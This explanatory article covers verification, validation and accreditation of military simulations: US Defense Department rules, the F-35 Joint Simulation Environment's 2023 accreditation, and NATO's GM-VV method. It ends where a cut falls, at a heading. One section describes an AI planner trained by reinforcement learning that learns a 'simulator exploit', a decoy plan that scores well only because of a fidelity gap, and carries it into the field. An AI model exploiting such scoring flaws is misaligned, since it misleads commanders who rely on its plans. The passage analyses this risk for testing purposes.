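# Verification, validation and accreditation of military simulations used to test AI planners

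## What does it mean to accredit a military simulation, and what does an AI planner use one for?

A military simulation imitates some part of war, from one missile in flight to a month of fighting across a region. Armed forces use simulations where a real trial would be too dangerous or too expensive, and they rely partly on the results to buy weapons, train staffs and compare war plans. Verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A) is the procedure a defence ministry uses to decide whether it may rely on a particular simulation for a particular job.

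The accreditation procedure developed around human analysts' use of simulations. An AI planner is an AI system that proposes or chooses military courses of action. It can use the same simulations, but it uses them differently, which affects how far the old checks can be relied on.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

The current American definitions come from a department-wide instruction, the Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024). Verification checks that a simulation does what its designers specified. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world for a stated use. Accreditation is the official decision that the simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose. The department's older guide for practitioners, *Key Concepts of VV&A* (2001), phrases verification as "Did I build the thing right?"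 and validation as "Did I build the right thing?"

Both validation and accreditation depend on the intended use, which is a written statement of the problem, how the user will run the simulation, and which outputs the user will rely on. A short example is "Choose between two ship designs by running a thousand simulated battles with each and comparing average losses."

Validators also need a referent, which is a body of knowledge about the real thing to compare the simulation with. The Air Force Institute of Technology (AFIT) counts measured data, other models, expert predictions and the equations of known physics among possible referents. Live data, which are measurements from real equipment and people in tests, exercises or combat, carry more weight than a second simulation because they can directly contradict the first, while a second simulation may share its assumptions.

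Verification and validation are technical checks, but *Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (Youngblood, Pace and colleagues, 2000) describes accreditation as a management judgment. Someone with authority weighs the evidence against the risk and can sign off on the simulation, accept it only within limits, ask for repairs or more evidence, or refuse it.

Verification checks whether a simulation's code follows its specification. It matters even when the simulation matches live data well, because those data cover only some range of conditions, called the validated region. Outside that region, verification supplies part of the reason to expect the simulation to behave sensibly. The Department of Defense's 2001 guide concedes that it would be reasonable to rely on a good match with reality alone if testers could try every situation that might arise in the simulation, but they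 cannot. Verification can also reveal ranges of inputs where the equations become unstable, so that users know to avoid them.

### One crossing and three mistakes

An invented example shows what each check covers. Blue must land troops on the far side of a strait under missile fire. It has 40 transports, and the crossing takes four hours. Red has 60 truck-mounted missile launchers along the coast. When a launcher fires, Blue's radars locate it, and 20 minutes later a Blue missile strikes that spot, with an 80% chance of destroying the launcher if it is still there. A surviving launcher can fire again 30 minutes after its last shot. The simulator scores a Blue plan by the number of transports that reach the shore, and its Red launchers never move after firing.

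Suppose a programmer enters a reload time of 300 minutes instead of the specified 30. Each launcher then fires once and cannot fire again for five hours, which is longer than the whole crossing, so every Blue plan looks safer than it should. Verification is the check for coding errors like this one. A tester can find the error by running a single launcher and timing its shots, which requires the specification but no knowledge of real missiles.

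Now suppose the code matches the specification, but the designers specified that the launchers stay still after firing, when real Red crews drive off within five minutes. Verification can't catch this error because it only checks the program against the specification. Catching it requires validation, which compares the simulation with a referent, such as film of Red's exercises.

The assumption greatly affects the score. Suppose a plan has Blue first send out a swarm of unmanned decoy boats. In the simulation, all 60 launchers fire at the decoys, Blue strikes all 60 launch points, and on average 48 launchers (60 × 0.8) are destroyed before the transports leave port, leaving an average of 12 to face them. In reality, the strikes would land on empty road and the transports would face nearly all 60. This mismatch between simulator and world is called a fidelity gap, and a plan that scores well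 only because of such a gap is called a simulator exploit.

Errors of this sort can stay hidden for a long time. The Department of Defense gives the example of the Mark 14 torpedo, which American submarines carried at the start of their war in 1941. The Navy had not fired one in a live test since 1926, even though the torpedo had a new exploder design from 1934, and it took until the middle of the war to find and correct three serious flaws. This failure of testing involved no simulation, but the guide warns that simulated tests could hide a flaw in the same way if the simulation's designer never thought of the circumstance that exposes it.

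The last mistake can happen without any error in the simulator. Suppose a logistics office built it to find out how many hours Blue's ports need to load and unload 40 transports, and included the launchers only so that the ships sail in small, spread-out groups. Whether the launchers move barely affects loading times, and the results agree with records from real ports, so the responsible official accredits the simulator for port planning. A year later, another office borrows it to score assault plans. The code still follows the specification, and the simulation is still accurate for its original use. The mistake is the decision to use it for something else, which officials try to prevent by tying accreditation to one stated use.

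### Fidelity for a purpose

The simulator keeps the launchers stationary in both the port study and the assault study. This simplification is harmless in the port study but causes ships to be sunk in the assault study. Judging how faithful the simulator is therefore requires knowing what it will be used for.

The Department of Defense gives an example with tanks. In a training exercise that mixes simulated and live tanks, the simulated ones must look real enough that participants cannot tell the difference. A study that compares weapons can use crude graphics, but the simulated losses must be accurate. Bigelow and Davis (2003), in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, likewise define validation as ensuring that a model is adequate "for the purposes at hand".

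Davis and Zeigler point out in *Multi-resolution Modeling and Integrated Families of Models* that good studies model in detail the parts their question is about. An ordinary campaign study may reduce all of logistics to tons per day and represent the fighting by brigades and squadrons. A logistics study may instead represent individual ships and airlifts and reduce all of combat to a demand for supplies. Davis and Zeigler consider it wrongheaded, even with fast computers, to expect one highly detailed model to serve every purpose, partly because nobody has the knowledge to fill in all the detail.

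Detail can also be deceptive. Davis and Zeigler describe a kind of model that represents every vehicle separately but moves them all in lockstep, calculates losses for the battalion as a whole and then divides them among the vehicles. The display looks like a tank battle, but the model doesn't simulate fighting by individual tanks, so an AI planner couldn't learn from it where to put a single tank.

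### Levels and kinds of simulation

Analysts sort combat simulations into four levels, from a single component to a whole war. The descriptions and program names below come from Davis and Zeigler (1997).

| Level | What it represents | Simulated time | Typical output | Named example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | One weapon or component, down to parts and physics | Less than a second to seconds | Performance of the system | No single one; research centres run many |
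| Engagement | One or a few friendly units against an enemy | Seconds to minutes | Probability of a kill | Brawler |
| Mission | A force of several platforms with several tasks | Minutes to hours | Exchange ratios (losses on each side) | EADSIM |
| Campaign | Joint and allied forces, heavily simplified | Days to weeks | Movement and shrinking of forces | Thunder |

An article in the online magazine War on the Rocks compares the levels to road maps. A driver plans a long trip on a highway map but needs a street map to find the house. In the strait, an engineering model would represent the seeker in the nose of one Red missile, an engagement model would pit that missile against one ship, and a mission model would represent the whole crossing. A campaign model, which simulates many forces over days or months and simplifies the individual fights, would address whether Blue can then hold the far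 shore for six weeks.

Models higher on this ladder take inputs from below, so the 80% chance of destroying a launcher used in the crossing must come from a more detailed model or a test range. Davis and Zeigler complain that such estimates too often had no documented basis (their example is the number of armoured vehicles destroyed per aircraft sortie), and that test-range data and campaign results are too far apart to connect easily. An AI that plans campaigns therefore depends on numbers passed up through a series of other models and tests.

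Simulations can also be classified by how much of them is real. Sandia National Laboratories' *LVC (Live-Virtual Constructive)* defines three types. A live simulation has real people with real equipment in real places. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Live Virtual Constructive (LVC) Considerations* gives the Integrated Training Exercise at Twentynine Palms, California, as an example. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated equipment. One example is Wargame 2000, a missile-defence simulation controlled by human operators, whose validation Youngblood and colleagues describe. In a constructive simulation, such as Thunder, the people are simulated too. AI planners that need a great many runs have to use constructive simulations because human participants cannot fight the same battle a million times.

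### How an AI planner differs from an analyst

Analysts also run simulations many times. In Monte Carlo analysis, one of the techniques in the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025), they run a model repeatedly with the same inputs to see how much the results vary by chance. In sensitivity analysis, they change the inputs to see which ones matter. An AI planner may run a simulator millions of times, but the number of runs is the smaller part of the difference between its use of a simulator and an analyst's.

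The larger difference is in how the next run is chosen. An analyst who follows the guidebook picks cases by a statistical design, which spreads them over the conditions of interest. A planner searching for a good plan picks its next attempt based on earlier scores, so its runs cluster where the scores are high, including where they are wrongly high.

When an analyst uses a simulation, the score goes into a report that a person reads. Someone who reads that Blue destroyed 48 launchers on the spots they had fired from may well ask why the launchers hadn't moved. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to raise a numerical score, the score changes the planner. After a million crossings against launchers that never move, the planner's behavior is fitted to launchers that never move. It carries that behavior into the next simulator and into the field, and the assumption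 may never have appeared on a page where a reader could spot it.

Some AI planners are less exposed to simulator errors. A planner that searches but does not learn is not changed by its million runs, so a simulator error affects only the plan, and rerunning the search on a corrected simulator can fix the plan. A language model that drafts three plans and has a simulator check them is even closer to a human analyst in how it uses the simulator.

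The usual safeguards depend on a person reading about the simulator's limits. When verification finds a range of inputs where the simulator is unreliable, a person can avoid that range, but an AI planner will avoid it only if someone builds the limit into the software. The Department of Defense also gives one role, the "user", to whoever has the problem to solve, sets the criteria, makes the accreditation decision and accepts the results. With an AI planner this role is split, because the software runs the simulation and the person who accepts the results may never have looked at a run.

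### Training, rejecting and predicting

Testing an AI planner in a simulator can mean training the planner, rejecting its bad plans, or predicting how well it would do in war. These are separate intended uses and have different requirements.

A simulator used for training needs to rank plans roughly as they would rank in reality, across every plan the planner might try, including strange ones. Its absolute numbers can be wrong. If it overstated losses by five transports under every plan, the best plan would still rank first. Launchers that never move distort the ranking, because they make the decoy plan score higher than plans that would work.

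A simulator used only to reject bad plans can meet a lower standard, since it has to be right only about failures. A plan that leaves the transports without fuel in mid-strait is bad whatever the launchers do. Even the false assumption that the launchers stand still might be tolerable here. If it makes Red an easier opponent, a plan that fails against stationary launchers should also fail against moving ones.

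But that condition has to be justified separately. A real launcher that drives away after each shot may need an hour before it can fire again, while the simulated one needs 30 minutes. If a Blue plan includes no strikes on the launchers, the simulated Red is more dangerous than the real one, and the simulator could reject a plan that would have worked. Passing such a filter is also weak evidence that a plan is good, because the decoy plan would pass easily.

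Prediction is the most demanding use of a simulation. A forecast that 35 of the 40 transports will arrive is useful only if the figure holds, within some stated margin, in a real war against an enemy trying to stop them. Few people who know combat models would promise that. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, judged that the central models of combat were arguably "almost entirely unvalidated" and that most of them never could be validated adequately. He still found six legitimate uses for such models, so a simulator that cannot predict may still be useful. Rejecting plans on grounds of fuel and distance seems a reasonable use. Training is a harder case, because a planner undergoing reinforcement learning treats every score as correct, whereas an analyst who knows that a model is bad can discount its output.

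## How does the US Defense Department decide that a simulation may be used?

Under the US Defense Department's current instruction, each military service and defence agency approves the simulations it uses, and no central office approves them for the whole department. The instruction took effect on 17 September 2024 and replaced one from 2009. Whoever builds or changes a simulation must verify and validate it throughout its life, and whoever uses it must accredit it for a specific intended use. These rules cover every model, simulation and set of associated data that supports a departmental decision, including spreadsheets for fuel planning as well as simulations of war.

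### Who validates which part

In the Department of Defense, the organisation that should know most about a subject has the final say on how simulations represent it. Each service decides how to represent its own forces in simulations or components that several organisations share. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) decides for all foreign forces, and the Defense Health Agency decides for medical models. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency leads on terrain.

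Suppose American forces were running the strait crossing from the earlier example. The Navy would have the final say on the transports and the DIA on Red's missile launchers, so the DIA would be responsible for correcting the false assumption that the launchers stay put after firing. The DIA can't bring Red's crews to a test range, so it would have to judge their habits from intelligence.

These authorities validate parts of a simulation. An accreditation authority, which is a person or organisation, decides whether to approve the whole simulation for a stated use. The instruction sets no minimum accuracy and no scale for how much checking to do. It requires only that the effort match the importance of the decision and the risk of relying on the results. An office sizing a warehouse can therefore do less checking than one predicting whether pilots will survive. This keeps small models affordable,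 but it also lets the organisation that wants the simulation's results largely decide how much checking is enough.

The written record of an accreditation must show, at a minimum, who did the checks and when, which version of the simulation they examined, the intended use, the acceptance criteria, the sources and dates of the data, the known limitations and assumptions, and who made the decision. The version matters because developers keep changing the software, so a check of last year's version may not hold for this year's. The Department also advises users to look at how others have used the simulation and whether earlier accreditations succeeded.

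### Four documents

The templates for these records come from MIL-STD-3022, the Department of Defense standard titled *Documentation of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation (VV&A) for Models and Simulation*. They cover two plans and two reports.

| Document | Main purpose | Sections of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation plan | Set the criteria and the method for judging the simulation | Accreditation method, expected problems, planned resources |
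| Verification and validation plan | Choose the checks that will produce the evidence | Checking method, expected problems, planned resources |
| Verification and validation report | Record what the checks found | Analysis of each check, recommendations, resources spent, lessons learned |
| Accreditation report | Record the assessment and recommend a decision | Assessment against the criteria, recommendations, resources spent, lessons learned |

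All four documents begin with the same three sections: the problem to be solved, the requirements with their acceptance criteria, and the simulation's assumptions, capabilities, limitations and risks. According to the standard, the documents overlap because different groups write them at different times and should share information. The overlap also lets a reader check whether the criteria changed between the first document and the last.

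For the strait, the accreditation plan might require that simulated launcher crews take as long to leave their firing positions as real crews do, to within one minute. The verification and validation plan would specify a comparison with film of Red's exercises. The verification and validation report would record that the simulated crews never leave. The accreditation report would recommend rejecting the simulation for assault planning, or limiting it to questions that do not depend on the launchers.

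Practice was less orderly in the five weapons programmes whose test plans Cortes, Wong and colleagues examined for the Pentagon in *Advance M&S in Acquisition T&E* (2021). The completeness of the simulation documents varied from plan to plan. Some programmes used the same set of linked models, but their plans lacked a consistent way to trace earlier tests of those models and did not describe how much rechecking was needed when the intended use changed. Five programmes are a small sample, but such gaps would let an office borrow a port-planning simulator to score assault plans. Cortes and colleagues also found the templates generic and the guidance on statistical methods thin.

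### Stricter rules for weapons tests

The Department's rules are more demanding when a simulation replaces part of a weapons test. In operational testing, military users try out a system under realistic combat conditions. Live-fire testing examines how well a system and its crew survive attack, or how well a weapon destroys its target. American law does not allow simulation alone to count as an operational test, but testers may simulate what they cannot do live, such as facing a large enemy air defence. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees both operational and live-fire testing.

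The current rules are in the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual that took effect on 9 December 2024 and replaced memoranda from 2002, 2016 and 2017. The manual does not apply when a staff uses a campaign model to compare war plans and no weapons test is involved, so the staff has only the general instruction to follow. A separate manual covers the testing of AI systems.

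The most important of the older memoranda was DOT&E's *Guidance on the Validation of Models and Simulation used in Operational Test* (2016). Michael Gilmore, then the director, complained that he had seen several models accredited after someone compared live and simulated results by eye and judged them "close enough", often without defining what that meant. He considered expert review and comparison with other models useful but not sufficient on their own, and he wanted formal statistical tests wherever possible. The 2017 memorandum repeated the demand for quantitative comparison.

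Under the 2024 manual, the accreditation authority starts by writing a plan, which must state what the simulation has to achieve and how much uncertainty in its results is acceptable. For operational tests, this authority is the operational test agency, a service's own testing organisation. Writing the plan first matters because a team that has already seen the results can choose a criterion that the simulation happens to meet.

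Next, the planners choose the **response variables**, which are the outputs they will compare with live data. For the strait, these might be the number of transports that arrive and the time a launcher takes to fire again. Comparing only the number of transports could be misleading, because a simulator could get the average right with missiles that are too accurate and crews that are too slow. Comparing the reload time as well would show that the crews are too slow.

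**Conditions.** The plan must also state the range of conditions the checks will cover, such as the number of launchers, the weather and the time of day. Planners must describe anything they will hold constant or leave out that could significantly change the results. The manual uses these statements to define what earlier pages called the validated region. It permits accreditation only after the checks are complete for the region in which testers intend to use the simulation.

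**Amount of data.** Testers must then justify how many live trials they need, usually by a power analysis, which calculates how likely a given number of trials is to reveal an error of a given size. Suppose the simulator gives each Blue strike an 80% chance of destroying a stationary launcher, but the true figure is 60%. Testers fire ten live missiles and agree beforehand to reject the simulator's figure if five or fewer destroy their targets. If the figure were right, they would wrongly reject it only about 3% of the time. But they would catch the actual error only about 37% of the time, so ten missiles that seem to agree with the simulator are poor evidence that it is right. If they fired forty missiles and rejected the figure at 27 or fewer successes, they would catch the error about 87% of the time and wrongly reject a correct figure about 4% of the time.

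The manual also recommends experimental designs that spread trials over the conditions of interest, and it requires live results to be directly comparable with simulated ones.

Testers must not validate a simulation with data that developers used to create, fit or train it. The 2016 memorandum did not include this rule. Suppose the designers had taken the 80% figure from 40 earlier firings, 32 of which succeeded. Comparing the simulator with those same firings would show perfect agreement only because the figure came from them.

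The manual also tells developers to keep improving the simulation with new test results. Under the rule, once they have adjusted the simulation to fit a set of firings, they can no longer use those firings to validate the new version, so each adjustment uses up live data. Developers can get more from each firing by recording the simulator's prediction first. Cortes and colleagues describe a naval programme that did this because testing by live missile firings alone would have taken more ships than it could afford. Its analysts used statistical tests to compare the predictions with the outcomes. They had few opportunities to match simulated results with live ones, which Cortes and colleagues regarded as a risk to the programme.

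**Uncertainty.** The general instruction presents uncertainty quantification, the estimation of how far simulated results may be off, as helpful but optional. The manual requires it for both statistical and systematic uncertainty, even where no live data exist. Statistical uncertainty comes from chance and shrinks as the number of samples grows. Systematic uncertainty comes from a constant error, which more samples do not reduce. For example, if the simulation wrongly keeps launchers stationary, a million runs will give a very precise but wrong average. Without live data to compare with the simulated results, estimates of systematic uncertainty are likely to depend heavily on judgement.

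Two accredited models can still produce meaningless results when engineers connect them. A radar model might assume that launchers stand still long enough to be located, while a strike model assumes that the radar's report is always current. The manual therefore also requires a check of the connected system. Gilmore had already written in 2016 that he cared most about whether the components and the environment together represented the real system.

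For programmes overseen by the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the simulation's managers must submit their plan for checking the simulation. The plan is due at least 30 days before the test, the required accreditation or the simulated runs that will count as results. The simulation must be accredited before those runs, unless DOT&E grants a waiver. DOT&E also does its own analysis of the evidence.

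The published text of the manual had no amendments in April 2025, and the published text of the general instruction had none in November 2025. The manual lists the cancelled 2009 edition of the instruction among its references, although the new edition had come out three months earlier.

### Where live data run out

Testers use simulation mostly for situations they cannot create in reality, so they often lack live data to compare it with. The Department of Defense allows them instead to vary the inputs to see which ones matter, compare the simulation with a more detailed model, or ask experts to review it. They may also divide the simulation into parts, validate each part in a laboratory or a partial live test, and then check the connections between the parts.

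Testers may sometimes extrapolate, or apply results to conditions they have not tested. The manual permits this where a physical law or other well-established knowledge supports it, provided that testers understand the simulation's limits and quantify the uncertainty. For example, they may be able to use known equations to calculate a missile's speed at 9,000 metres from its speed at 8,000. Nothing comparable predicts what a Red crew will do after its first hour under fire, and campaign models contain many similarly unsupported assumptions.

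Under the manual, a lack of live data may also, in some instances, "prevent" accreditation for the conditions concerned. In the 2016 DOT&E memorandum, Gilmore was blunter, calling it "extremely dangerous" to apply a simulation under conditions that differed significantly from those of its validation. He listed three options for cases where validation failed or data were inadequate. Officials could stop using the model and consider whether to repair it, collect the missing data, or state clearly which areas lacked validation and consider more live testing, an option that already allowed a simulation with known gaps to stay in use.

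For several years from fiscal 2010, DOT&E reported annually that it could make only limited use of missile defence simulation data for quantitative evaluations because the models lacked accreditation. Live tests and system development continued, but DOT&E could not put firm numbers on performance in situations that nobody had tested live.

### The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment

The Joint Simulation Environment is a simulator at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland, built for operational testing of the F-35 fighter. Real pilots sit in simulated cockpits, which makes it a virtual simulation. A model called "F-35 In-A-Box" represents the aircraft, and other models represent friendly forces, enemy aircraft, missiles and radars.

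The operational test needed the simulator because American test ranges could not reproduce the number and type of modern air defences that the F-35 might face. In its annual report for fiscal 2020, DOT&E called the simulator the only place to evaluate the aircraft adequately, other than combat against an enemy of similar strength. The test plan called for 64 trials in the simulator, which were 42% of all the required mission trials according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a chapter in DOT&E's fiscal 2022 report.

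The simulator was due by the end of 2017, but by the 2020 report it was more than three years late, and DOT&E expected the trials in mid-to-late 2021. The buildings, cockpits and simulated terrain existed by then, but engineers had not finished connecting and tuning the models. Several models did not interact correctly, and pandemic travel limits prevented the teams that could have fixed them from working together in person. DOT&E had earlier also cited contractual delays.

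By October 2022, the accreditation authority had rated 74% of the evidence packages for individual components as likely to pass. The team had reduced the number of "must-fix" faults to two and was starting to check whether the models worked correctly together. The programme expected to run the trials in August 2023. DOT&E considered that date at risk because the remaining checks would probably reveal new faults.

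The F-35 Executive Committee accredited the simulator "with limitations" on 1 September 2023. According to DOT&E's fiscal 2023 chapter, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, 65 deficiencies against the original requirements were still open. They affected the aircraft model, the simulated battlefield, and other models of enemy and friendly systems. The two faults counted the year before were only those serious enough to require repair, so the figures aren't comparable. DOT&E reviewed the workarounds for the 65 deficiencies, judged that the testing would be adequate and allowed it to proceed.

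Pilots then flew all 64 trials in September, finishing on the 21st, less than three weeks after the accreditation. Eleven trials were defences against enemy aircraft, 22 were defences against cruise missiles, and 31 were combined attack missions against enemy aircraft, ground targets and air defences. DOT&E published its combined test report in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March.

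### What the simulator was compared with

The live data for validating the simulator were to come from F-35 flights over open-air ranges. Instruments on the aircraft recorded mock battles, and ground equipment imitated the signals of modern air-defence radars. In 2020 DOT&E insisted on using such flights, warning that without them the simulator might misrepresent the aircraft's performance and mislead commanders and Congress.

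DOT&E's public accounts of the simulator in 2020, 2022 and 2023 do not disclose which flights the validators used for the comparison, how closely the simulated F-35 matched the real one, or how large a mismatch the criteria allowed, so an outside reader cannot judge how good the match was. Some of this information is surely secret for good reason, since a list of the simulator's errors could reveal something about the aircraft to an enemy.

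Even with publication, validation would still be difficult because the programme built the simulator to represent enemy defences too numerous and too modern for any test range. Open-air flights can show whether the simulated F-35 detects one imitation radar at the right distance, but they cannot show directly whether a whole network of real enemy radars and missiles would behave as the simulated network does. To judge that, validators need intelligence about the enemy, tests of separate parts and physical reasoning. The most important trials therefore involved conditions at least partly beyond those that live data could cover.

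### Did the procedure work?

The accreditation came 15 months before the 2024 manual, so the 2016 and 2017 memoranda were still the current guidance. An accreditation with limitations resembles Gilmore's third option, in which testers use a simulation and state clearly where it falls short. One could see the outcome as a success for the procedure or as a concession to the schedule.

The long delay is the best evidence that the process worked. For nearly six years after the original deadline, officials left the operational test unfinished rather than count results from a simulator that was not ready. The team gave priority to faults that would affect the validity of the trials. The committee attached limitations when it accredited the simulator, and DOT&E then made its own assessment. The simulator could have been sound despite its 65 open deficiencies, because any large simulator has faults,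 and testers can avoid or allow for the ones they know about. For example, a fault in the model of one missile would matter little in trials that did not include that missile.

Part of the evidence that schedule pressure set the standard comes from an account by the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center (AFOTEC). Delays continued until late 2022, when the F-35's operational test team recommended what AFOTEC calls a "non-traditional" approach to accreditation. Members of the test team joined the group checking the simulator and took overall charge of the simulator programme. AFOTEC presents the change as a success and credits it with speeding up accreditation. The testers did bring experience that the programme needed, but they were also helping to manage, check and approve a simulator that they needed to finish their own test.

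Officials also had strong reasons to find the simulator good enough. There was no other place to hold the trials, and rejecting the simulator would have left the operational test incomplete after years of waiting. By the end of September 2023, factories had already produced 628 F-35s for the American services, according to DOT&E, although the Pentagon had not yet approved full-rate production.

None of this shows that anyone lowered a criterion. Better management can speed up honest work, and if the criteria were easy to relax, someone would probably have relaxed them before 2023. This could be checked against the acceptance criteria and the dates of any changes to them, the severity of the 65 deficiencies, and the measured differences between the simulator and the open-air flights. On the public evidence, the long wait counts in favour of the procedure, but it would be unwise to cite this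 accreditation as proof that the simulator predicts combat accurately.

### The next accreditation

The 2023 decision applied to the operational test and to the version of the simulator used for it. The F-35's software has since changed, and the simulator needs a new aircraft model to match. According to DOT&E's fiscal 2025 chapter, *F-35 Lightning II*, engineers began installing this model at Patuxent River in August 2024. They planned to have a first version running by the end of 2025, after limited checks that existing functions still worked. The verification and validation required for accreditation were to follow and continue through fiscal 2026.

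Formal accreditation was planned for early in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. A second site, at Nellis in Nevada, is to follow, with both sites accredited by the last quarter of that fiscal year. These decisions will fall under the 2024 manual, which requires officials to review earlier verification and validation, including the 2023 evidence, for compliance with the new rules and relevance to the new use before reusing it.

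AFOTEC also wants to use the simulator for training, developing tactics and testing other aircraft. DOT&E had already expressed concern in 2020, when the F-35 programme moved management of the simulator into its training office, because the simulator still needed enough fidelity for scored tests.

Each major software change creates more of this work, and the simulator has lagged behind the aircraft. The aircraft software for the next trials first flew in December 2021, almost five years before its simulated version is due to be accredited. In its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E said the programme had contracted for only one further aircraft model after the release due in 2026, and called this unacceptable.

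## How does NATO practice differ?

NATO's main method for checking simulations, the Generic Methodology for Verification and Validation (GM-VV), is non-binding guidance. It leaves the final decision to the nation or organisation that will use the simulation. GM-VV calls this decision "acceptance", while the American term is "accreditation".

The method grew out of REVVA, a series of European projects that looked for a common approach to verification and validation. A NATO task group, MSG-073, then developed it with the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization (SISO), an international body that writes standards for connecting simulations. SISO classes it as a recommended practice. Voogd writes in *GM-VV Part 3* that the method is meant to help people argue why a simulation is acceptable or unacceptable for a specific intended use.

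### From a goal to a recommendation

Work under GM-VV starts with the user's goal. The checking team breaks this goal into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test, and writes acceptability criteria for them. It then decides what evidence would show whether the simulation meets each criterion. Once it has the evidence, the team makes claims about the criteria and combines those claims into a recommendation to accept or reject the simulation.

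For the strait crossing, the downward half might look like this:

- **Goal:** find out whether the simulator can rank assault plans by the number of transports that arrive
  - **Transports cross as real ships do**
    - Criterion: simulated crossing times are within 15 minutes of real ones. Evidence: the Navy's sailing records.
  - **Surviving launchers fire at a realistic rate**
    - Criterion: a launcher needs about 30 minutes between shots. Evidence: a timed run of one simulated launcher, compared with intelligence reports on real ones.
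  - **Blue's strikes destroy launchers as often as real strikes would**
    - Criterion: the 80% chance of destroying a stationary launcher passes an agreed statistical test. Evidence: 40 live firings.
    - Criterion: simulated crews leave their firing positions as quickly as real crews, to within one minute. Evidence: film of Red's exercises.

Suppose the crossing times and the reload time match, and 31 of the 40 live missiles destroy their targets, which is enough to pass. But the film shows real crews driving off within five minutes, while the simulated crews never leave. The simulator has met three of the four criteria, so a team that added up marks might give it 75% and accept it.

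The tree leads to a different answer. The claim that Blue's strikes destroy launchers as often as real strikes do must meet both of its criteria, because an accurate missile destroys no launcher if it hits an empty road. That claim therefore fails, and the top claim depends on it, so the team recommends rejecting the simulator for ranking assault plans.

A reader who disagrees with the recommendation can trace it back to the film and challenge that evidence. Another team can also reuse part of the work, such as the evidence on crossing times if it wants the simulator only for sailing schedules. The American documentation standard, MIL-STD-3022, also lists reuse as one reason for keeping records.

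The tree contains only the questions that someone thought to ask. If the team had left out the criterion about crews leaving their positions, every remaining criterion would have passed and the recommendation would have been to accept. An expert on missile launchers might notice the gap, but only if the team showed them the tree.

### Matching the checks to the risk

Voogd writes that complete verification and validation of a simulation exists only in theory, and that projects often lose part of the time and money set aside for it because developers run late or customers ask for extra features.

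GM-VV recommends basing the depth of checking on use risk, the harm that could follow if the simulation is unfit for its intended use. The team lists and ranks the risks, then addresses the most serious ones first, using its most rigorous techniques. If the budget shrinks, it drops the checks for the least serious risks first. The team then reports which risks remain because a check was limited or omitted.

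Suppose the team at the strait has 12 weeks to check the simulation and plans to spend six on the launchers' movements, four on the accuracy of Blue's strikes and two on crossing times. Halfway through, it loses two weeks. The team drops the work on crossing times and tells the official who makes the decision that nobody has checked them.

This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it relies on the ranking being right before any checks have begun. If everyone believes that launchers stay put after firing, checking their movements will go to the bottom of the list. The budget cut would then remove the one check that could expose the false assumption. A team can reduce this danger by starting with a sensitivity analysis. This would show that letting the launchers drive away greatly changes the result of the decoy plan, which is a good reason to move that assumption up the list even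 if nobody doubts it.

### Who does the checking

GM-VV separates the client, who needs to know whether the simulation is acceptable, from the supplier that verifies and validates it. Another supplier builds the simulation. For verification and validation, a project manager handles the plan, budget and schedule, while a technical team gathers the evidence. One organisation may fill several of these roles.

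How far apart the builders and the checkers should be is a matter of choice. Voogd describes four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who controls the checking |
|---|---|
| Outside supplier | An organisation separate from the one that develops the simulation |
| Separate unit in the same organisation | A manager with a separate budget who reports to senior management |
| Sub-project | A manager on the same level as the development manager, with one programme manager above both |
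| Work package | The development manager, so there is no independence |

Making the checks more independent takes more management but, done well, makes them more effective. For a small project in which everyone does a bit of everything, Voogd considers it reasonable to run the checks as a work package. For large, complex or safety-critical projects he recommends a separate checking project with its own manager and plan, staffed by a mix of insiders and outsiders.

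The F-35 simulator ended up with less separation than that, because its operational testers helped both manage and check it. This put builders and checkers under shared leadership, much as in a sub-project. GM-VV would have allowed this arrangement, subject to weighing it against cost, time and risk.

Checking is harder when it starts after the simulation is finished, as happens when an organisation buys or borrows an existing one. Voogd calls this approach less efficient and recommends having an outside supplier do the checking. The checkers need the simulation itself, its design documents and its earlier test data. The developer may regard some of these as trade secrets, and a defence ministry may have classified others. An office that borrowed the port-planning simulator to test assault plans would be in this position.

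Organisations that do such work regularly may find it cheaper to keep a permanent checking staff than to assemble a new team each time. The Netherlands has one at Q-tility, an expertise centre that has carried out case studies with GM-VV. Voogd, who works there, lists falling quality, loss of experienced staff and failure to reuse earlier lessons among the signs that an organisation should consider a permanent staff.

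### Simulations that belong to several nations

Allies often train or plan together by connecting their own simulations over a network into what engineers call a federation. Two more NATO task groups, MSG-019 and MSG-054, worked on how to validate federations. As with any connected models, a federation can be invalid even if each simulation in it is valid.

Suppose one ally supplies the model of Red's launchers and another supplies the model of Blue's strikes. Both models are good. In the launcher model, crews fire and drive off within five minutes, as the film shows they should. The strike model's 80% success rate agrees with live firings at stationary targets. It looks up the target's position at the moment of impact, which made no difference in its programmers' own studies because the targets never moved.

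When the two models are connected, a launcher fires and drives away, but twenty minutes later the strike model looks up the launcher's current position and hits it there, with an 80% chance of destroying it. Blue again destroys 48 of the 60 launchers on average, and the decoy plan again looks highly effective. This could happen even if each ally had a correct validation report for its own model.

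The allies could find the fault by letting one launcher fire and drive off, striking the place it fired from, and seeing whether the launcher survives. This test is simple and wouldn't require them to share any code. But someone has to be responsible for thinking of it, and neither ally's own validation would have included it. The federation therefore needs its own criteria in addition to those for its parts. MSG-054 worked on an "overlay", a set of checks added to the steps engineers already follow when they build a federation, so that checking can begin while the partners are still agreeing on the federation's purpose.

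Secrecy makes the problem worse. An ally may connect its missile model to a shared exercise but refuse to reveal the missile's true range or the data behind it. The others can watch what the model does but can't judge whether it is right. They may have to accept the owner's word or use the federation only for questions in which the missile's range matters little.

Allies can also disagree about the enemy, and the Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say only in American simulations. If two allies have different estimates of how fast Red's crews drive off, they have to negotiate a common figure or run the federation with both. Running both is probably better for a study, because it shows whether the disagreement affects which plan performs best.

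### How large is the difference from American practice?

The contrast depends on which American rules one has in mind.

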